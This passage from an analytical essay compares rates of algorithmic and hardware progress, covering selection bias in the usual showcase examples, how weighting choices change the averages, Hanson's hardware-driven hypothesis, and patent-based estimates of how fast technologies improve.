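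That is a weak conclusion, because nobody claims to have drawn SAT, linear programming and factoring at random. People may have chosen them because they improved quickly, but also because they were important, their progress was easy to measure, or many researchers worked on them. Any of the last three reasons could also lead to a set of fast improvers. For example, if algorithms improved faster than hardware for 70 percent of the problems that matter to industry, a random sample of three would all be fast improvers about a third of the time. Nobody knows the true share for important problems, so the calculation can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

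The calculation also treats the three problems as independent, but all three had public benchmarks and rival teams. If that kind of attention speeds up work on any problem, success on one makes success on the others more likely.

A bigger problem is that the survey's 30 percent refers to worst-case step counts, while the showcase domains are known for timed programs and factoring records. Under the survey's rules at n = 1 million, linear programming would probably beat hardware by a huge margin, while SAT and factoring would score zero. If three domains were drawn at random, one success would be the most likely result, with a probability of 3 × 0.30 × 0.70², or 44 percent. The showcase domains therefore look quite ordinary by the survey's measure, though this doesn't make them typical in practice. The 3 percent figure wrongly combines the survey's rate for step counts with successes judged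 by running times and records.

The survey is more useful for calculating how much selection could distort the estimate. Fourteen percent of its families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. Someone who looks up five families at random and reports only the fastest has a 53 percent chance (1 − 0.86⁵) of reporting one that improved this fast, although the median family improved by 15 percent a year at n = 1 million. Someone who looks up ten has a 62 percent chance of finding at least three that improved faster than hardware. An author could therefore give a very misleading impression after a fairly short search, even if every number were correct.

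### Typical of what?

The survey counts every family once, which is the right way to estimate how fast a randomly chosen textbook problem improves. A company with a large computing bill would want to give more weight to the problems its machines spend the most time on. A research funder might weight problems by the number of people working on them. The three methods can give very different averages, as in this invented example.

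| Problem | Speedup per year | Equal weight | Share of computing time | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting records | 2% | 33% | 70% | 5% |
| Planning routes | 20% | 33% | 20% | 25% |
| Checking circuits | 50% | 33% | 10% | 70% |
| **Average speedup** | | **24%** | **10%** | **40%** |

Against the survey's hardware baseline of 32 percent a year, algorithms win only if we weight by researchers.

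Even 10 percent is too high for a company whose workload stays the same. After ten years, checking circuits is 58 times faster but sorting is only 1.2 times faster, and the whole workload still takes 61 percent of its original time, a speedup of 5 percent a year. The problem that improves most slowly takes up a growing share of the total time, much as the sequential part of a program does under Amdahl's law.

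The best argument for using SAT, linear programming and factoring as examples is that algorithms should be weighted by how much people use them. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, and oil companies were already paying for linear programming around 1960. On this view, the famous examples may be a reasonable sample of the problems that matter, even if they don't represent all problems well.

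The sceptic can reply that heavy use may follow from speedups. In the example, suppose that faster circuit checks lead engineers to run 500 times as many of them. Checking circuits then takes up 59 percent of computing time, and weighting by the new shares raises the average from 10 percent to 31 percent, even though the three speedups are unchanged. Weighting by today's use partly favours problems because they improved, so a fair test would use weights from the start of the period.

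Linear programming passes that test, since it had paying users decades before its rapid progress from 1988 to 2004. SAT probably does worse, because much of its industrial use must have come after the speedups of the 1990s. Factoring hardly fits the argument, because it probably takes up a tiny share of the world's computing time, even though it matters greatly for encryption.

Weighting by research effort is harder because there is almost no data on it. Grace noted that even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how many of the ideas came from other people. An effort-weighted average also can't show what would happen if a neglected problem got more attention. That depends on progress per researcher, which in the invented example is slightly higher for route planning than for circuit checking, even though route planning improves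 more slowly.

### Counting only the families that improved

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) summarize the survey more optimistically. They acknowledge that around half of the families improved little or not at all, but write that those that did improve typically kept pace with Moore's law or beat it, at least for moderately sized problems. The survey's median improvement rates at its three input sizes, 6, 15 and 28 percent a year, are all below its hardware baseline.

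Both statements can be true, because Erdil and Besiroglu's statement is about the half of families that improved. If exactly half improved, doubling the share of all families that beat hardware gives the share among those that improved. The last column also leaves out the 14 percent of families with extreme gains.

| Input size | Beat hardware, all families | Beat hardware, improved families | Beat hardware, improved families without extreme gains |
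|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 36% | 11% |
| 1 million | 30% | 60% | 44% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 86% | 81% |

Their reading is right for large inputs but wrong for inputs of a thousand items. At a million items, it holds only if the algorithm families with extreme gains are included. Without them, fewer than half of the families that improved did so faster than hardware.

The conditional figure is an estimate of how fast a problem will improve if it improves at all. A forecaster usually doesn't know whether it will. Averaging only the problems that improved is a mild form of choosing examples by their results, even when done openly.

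A fairer way to leave out some of the zeros is to exclude the 19 percent of families whose first algorithm already took n log n steps or fewer, because anyone could have seen at the start that they had little room to improve. This raises the share that beat hardware at a million items from 30 percent to at most 37 percent. The condition that raises it to 60 percent requires knowing the result, so a forecaster could not have applied it in advance.

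### Do algorithms keep pace with hardware for a reason?

The choice of examples would matter less if something tied algorithms to hardware. The two rates should then be similar in most domains, including the ones nobody thought to cite. The economist Robin Hanson took up this idea in 2013, when he judged that the typical rates were well within a factor of two of each other. He found this odd. Huge companies develop chips with large, coordinated research budgets, while algorithms come mostly from small groups of specialists who watch and copy one another. He considered four explanations:

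- Both technologies are digital, which makes it easier to reason about them formally. But he thought that many other digital technologies improved much more slowly.
- Both fields benefit from better software tools, though people who describe the fields don't give these tools much credit.
- Better algorithms drive progress in chips. This didn't match what he had heard.
- Better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Researchers always have plenty of decent ideas, but need computing power to explore them, so faster machines let them find more of the good ones.

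He thought the last explanation roughly fitted what he knew about algorithm design. He soon added a variant, in which people already know a better algorithm but can't use it on small machines. The SAT solver siege behaved somewhat like this in the Time Leap Challenge, where it beat the older Grasp only on the newer computer.

#### Testing the hardware explanation

By 2013 the speed of single processors was growing slowly, while parallel hardware was still improving quickly. If Hanson is right that progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms, improvement in serial algorithms should have slowed too, while parallel algorithms should have kept improving until parallel hardware slowed. He concluded that governments should prefer to fund hardware research, because better algorithms would follow anyway, and he saw less prospect of huge gains from algorithms that improve themselves.

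The record of optimization solvers fits Hanson's prediction fairly well. Progress in linear programming algorithms slowed sharply after 2004, around the time that progress in single-processor speed did, and the recent signs of faster progress involve graphics processors. But most of the slowdown happened before Hanson wrote, so it is a weak test of his prediction.

Textbook algorithms don't fit well with the idea that faster hardware drives algorithmic progress. Improvements to them became rarer after the 1970s, even while single processors were still speeding up quickly. Parallel improvements have outnumbered sequential ones since the 1980s. Hanson expected this pattern, but it began about two decades before serial hardware slowed down. Kadane recalls proposing his algorithm on the spot in a seminar, and it is hard to see how a faster computer would have helped. Hardware more plausibly drives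 progress in solvers, whose developers test ideas on thousands of instances, than in methods that people can work out and prove on paper.

Matthew Barnett made a related argument about AI in 2023, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He listed three possible sources of better algorithms: theoretical insights that people can use at once, insights that help only at a large enough scale, and experiments that need a lot of computing power. Only the last two give a reason for algorithms and hardware to improve at similar rates. Barnett, who credits Hanson with the point, took this as a reason to think computing power matters most, but he recommended accepting that conclusion only tentatively.

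Later studies of AI support parts of this argument. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains in training, extrapolated to the largest models of 2025, to two changes that help much more at large scale: the switch to the transformer design and a new balance between model size and training data. But in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation researchers had used to develop each of a list of innovations. By his estimates, half of them would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, a type of AI chip, which would mean that hardware isn't the only driver of progress.

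*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve through experiments that use computing power. Under this assumption, if computing power grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. Its forecast shows what would follow from the assumption but isn't evidence for it.

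#### An explanation from investment

The two rates could also match without one driving the other. *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, a post by one of the two researchers behind the computer vision paper, observes that progress in many fields splits about evenly between using more resources and using them better. The post explains this with a model in which people divide a growing budget between the two. Each factor F then grows at the rate

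growth of F = θ × I^λ ÷ F^β

where I is the money spent on improving F, and θ is a constant. A larger λ means that extra spending helps more, and a larger β means that progress gets harder faster as F rises.

If people always spend money where it helps most and growth becomes steady, each factor grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the budget. If the budget grows 10 percent a year, a factor whose λ/β is 1 also grows 10 percent, and one whose λ/β is 0.5 grows 5 percent. An even split between hardware and algorithms therefore requires λ/β to be about the same for both, and according to the post, there is no good reason to expect this in advance.

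The numbers don't fit very well either. The post uses a ratio of 1 for spending on computing power and cites an estimate of about 2.5 for computer vision software. If these were the only two factors, software would account for about 71 percent of progress, but the post reports 40 percent for computer vision. The post also warns that the model works badly for niche problems, because worldwide demand for chips pays for Moore's law. SAT and factoring are niche problems, since nobody designs ordinary processors mainly for them.

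#### Is there a match to explain?

Hanson's evidence came largely from showcase domains. It included Grötschel's planning model, early results from Grace's report, and a claim about the N-body problem of calculating how objects move under one another's gravity. Hardware had reportedly brought a 10⁷-fold gain on that problem over 30 years, and software a 10¹⁰-fold gain. The annual rates, 71 and 115 percent, are within a factor of two of each other, but the totals differ by a factor of a thousand. Barnett also cited Grace, along with Koch and colleagues' tests of optimization solvers, so the two arguments don't rest on independent samples.

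Even within one domain, analyses can differ on how much of the progress came from algorithms and how much from hardware. According to the post on parity, each contributed about half of the progress in chess programs up to 2015. The post estimates that a 2015-era program would have scored about 3,000 rating points on 1997 hardware, compared with about 2,500 for 1997 programs, and about 3,400 on 2015 hardware. But a 2022 analysis by Adamczewski, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that hardware had been roughly twice as important as software.

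Selection could also by itself produce much of the match between gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. People who want to compare algorithms with Moore's law have little reason to mention a problem whose algorithms did not improve. The most extreme gains are hard to time, because the old program never finishes. The remaining examples are problems whose algorithms improved quickly but whose old programs still finish, and on these the gain from algorithms may often be of the same order as the gain from hardware. Neither kind of selection applies in the same way to the survey, where the algorithms show no common rate of improvement that hardware could explain.

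Progress on a benchmark can exaggerate progress in its own field too. Barnett warned that measurements on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, probably overstate how fast AI algorithms improve in general, because some techniques help only with ImageNet. A 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match an image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months, but Erdil and Besiroglu show that this kind of estimate can vary about tenfold, depending on whether the target accuracy is easy or hard to reach. Their own estimate for ImageNet is a halving every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 25 months, which is equivalent to efficiency gains of about 39 to 700 percent a year.

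### Nearly every patented technology

Another way to avoid choosing examples is to estimate a rate for everything. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to do this for US patents. Their method has three steps:

1. Sort the patents into 1,757 domains, each made up of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. The domains cover 97 percent of the US patent system.
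2. Work out how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents.
3. Take 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured over many years, and use the relationship between centrality and improvement in these to predict a rate for every domain.

The average domain improves by about 19 percent a year, and 83 percent of domains improve by less than 25 percent. The slowest, at 2 percent, is mechanical skin treatment for removing hair and wrinkles. The fastest, at 216 percent, is a type of system for exchanging information over several channels, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

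Only 201 domains, or 11 percent, improve faster than the 36.5 percent a year that the method predicts for computer chips. The chance that three domains drawn at random would all improve faster than chips is about one in 670. The same kind of calculation gave 3 percent for textbook algorithms with inputs of a million items, but it used a slightly lower hardware baseline and actual histories instead of predictions.

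The weights make a large difference here too. If each patent counts equally, rather than each domain, the 50 largest domains average about 49 percent a year, two and a half times the average for all domains. Patents are a rough sign of research effort, so a reader who starts with the busiest fields will see much faster progress than one who picks fields at random. Across all the domains, however, the researchers found that the number of patents was a poor guide to the rate of improvement.

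Magee told MIT News that the domains that improve faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms. This gives some support to an explanation Hanson doubted, that digital technologies simply improve faster. It also counts against algorithms and chips sharing a cause as general as economic growth or the speed at which researchers communicate, which should have produced equally fast progress in many other fields.

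The rates for software are also the least trustworthy. Singh notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured the performance of software as a whole over long periods, so the method must extrapolate from other technologies. The 30 measured technologies cover less than 15 percent of US patents. Someone had recorded their performance for years, probably because it was easy to measure and people cared about it. The study therefore avoids selection in its list of technologies but still predicts their rates using data from a selected group.

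A patent domain is also much broader than an algorithm family. It can include a whole system of hardware, software and business methods, whereas sorting or maximum subarray is a single mathematical problem. Both studies found slow or moderate progress in most cases and very fast progress in a few. But even if a software domain improves by 100 percent a year, a particular algorithm in it may not.
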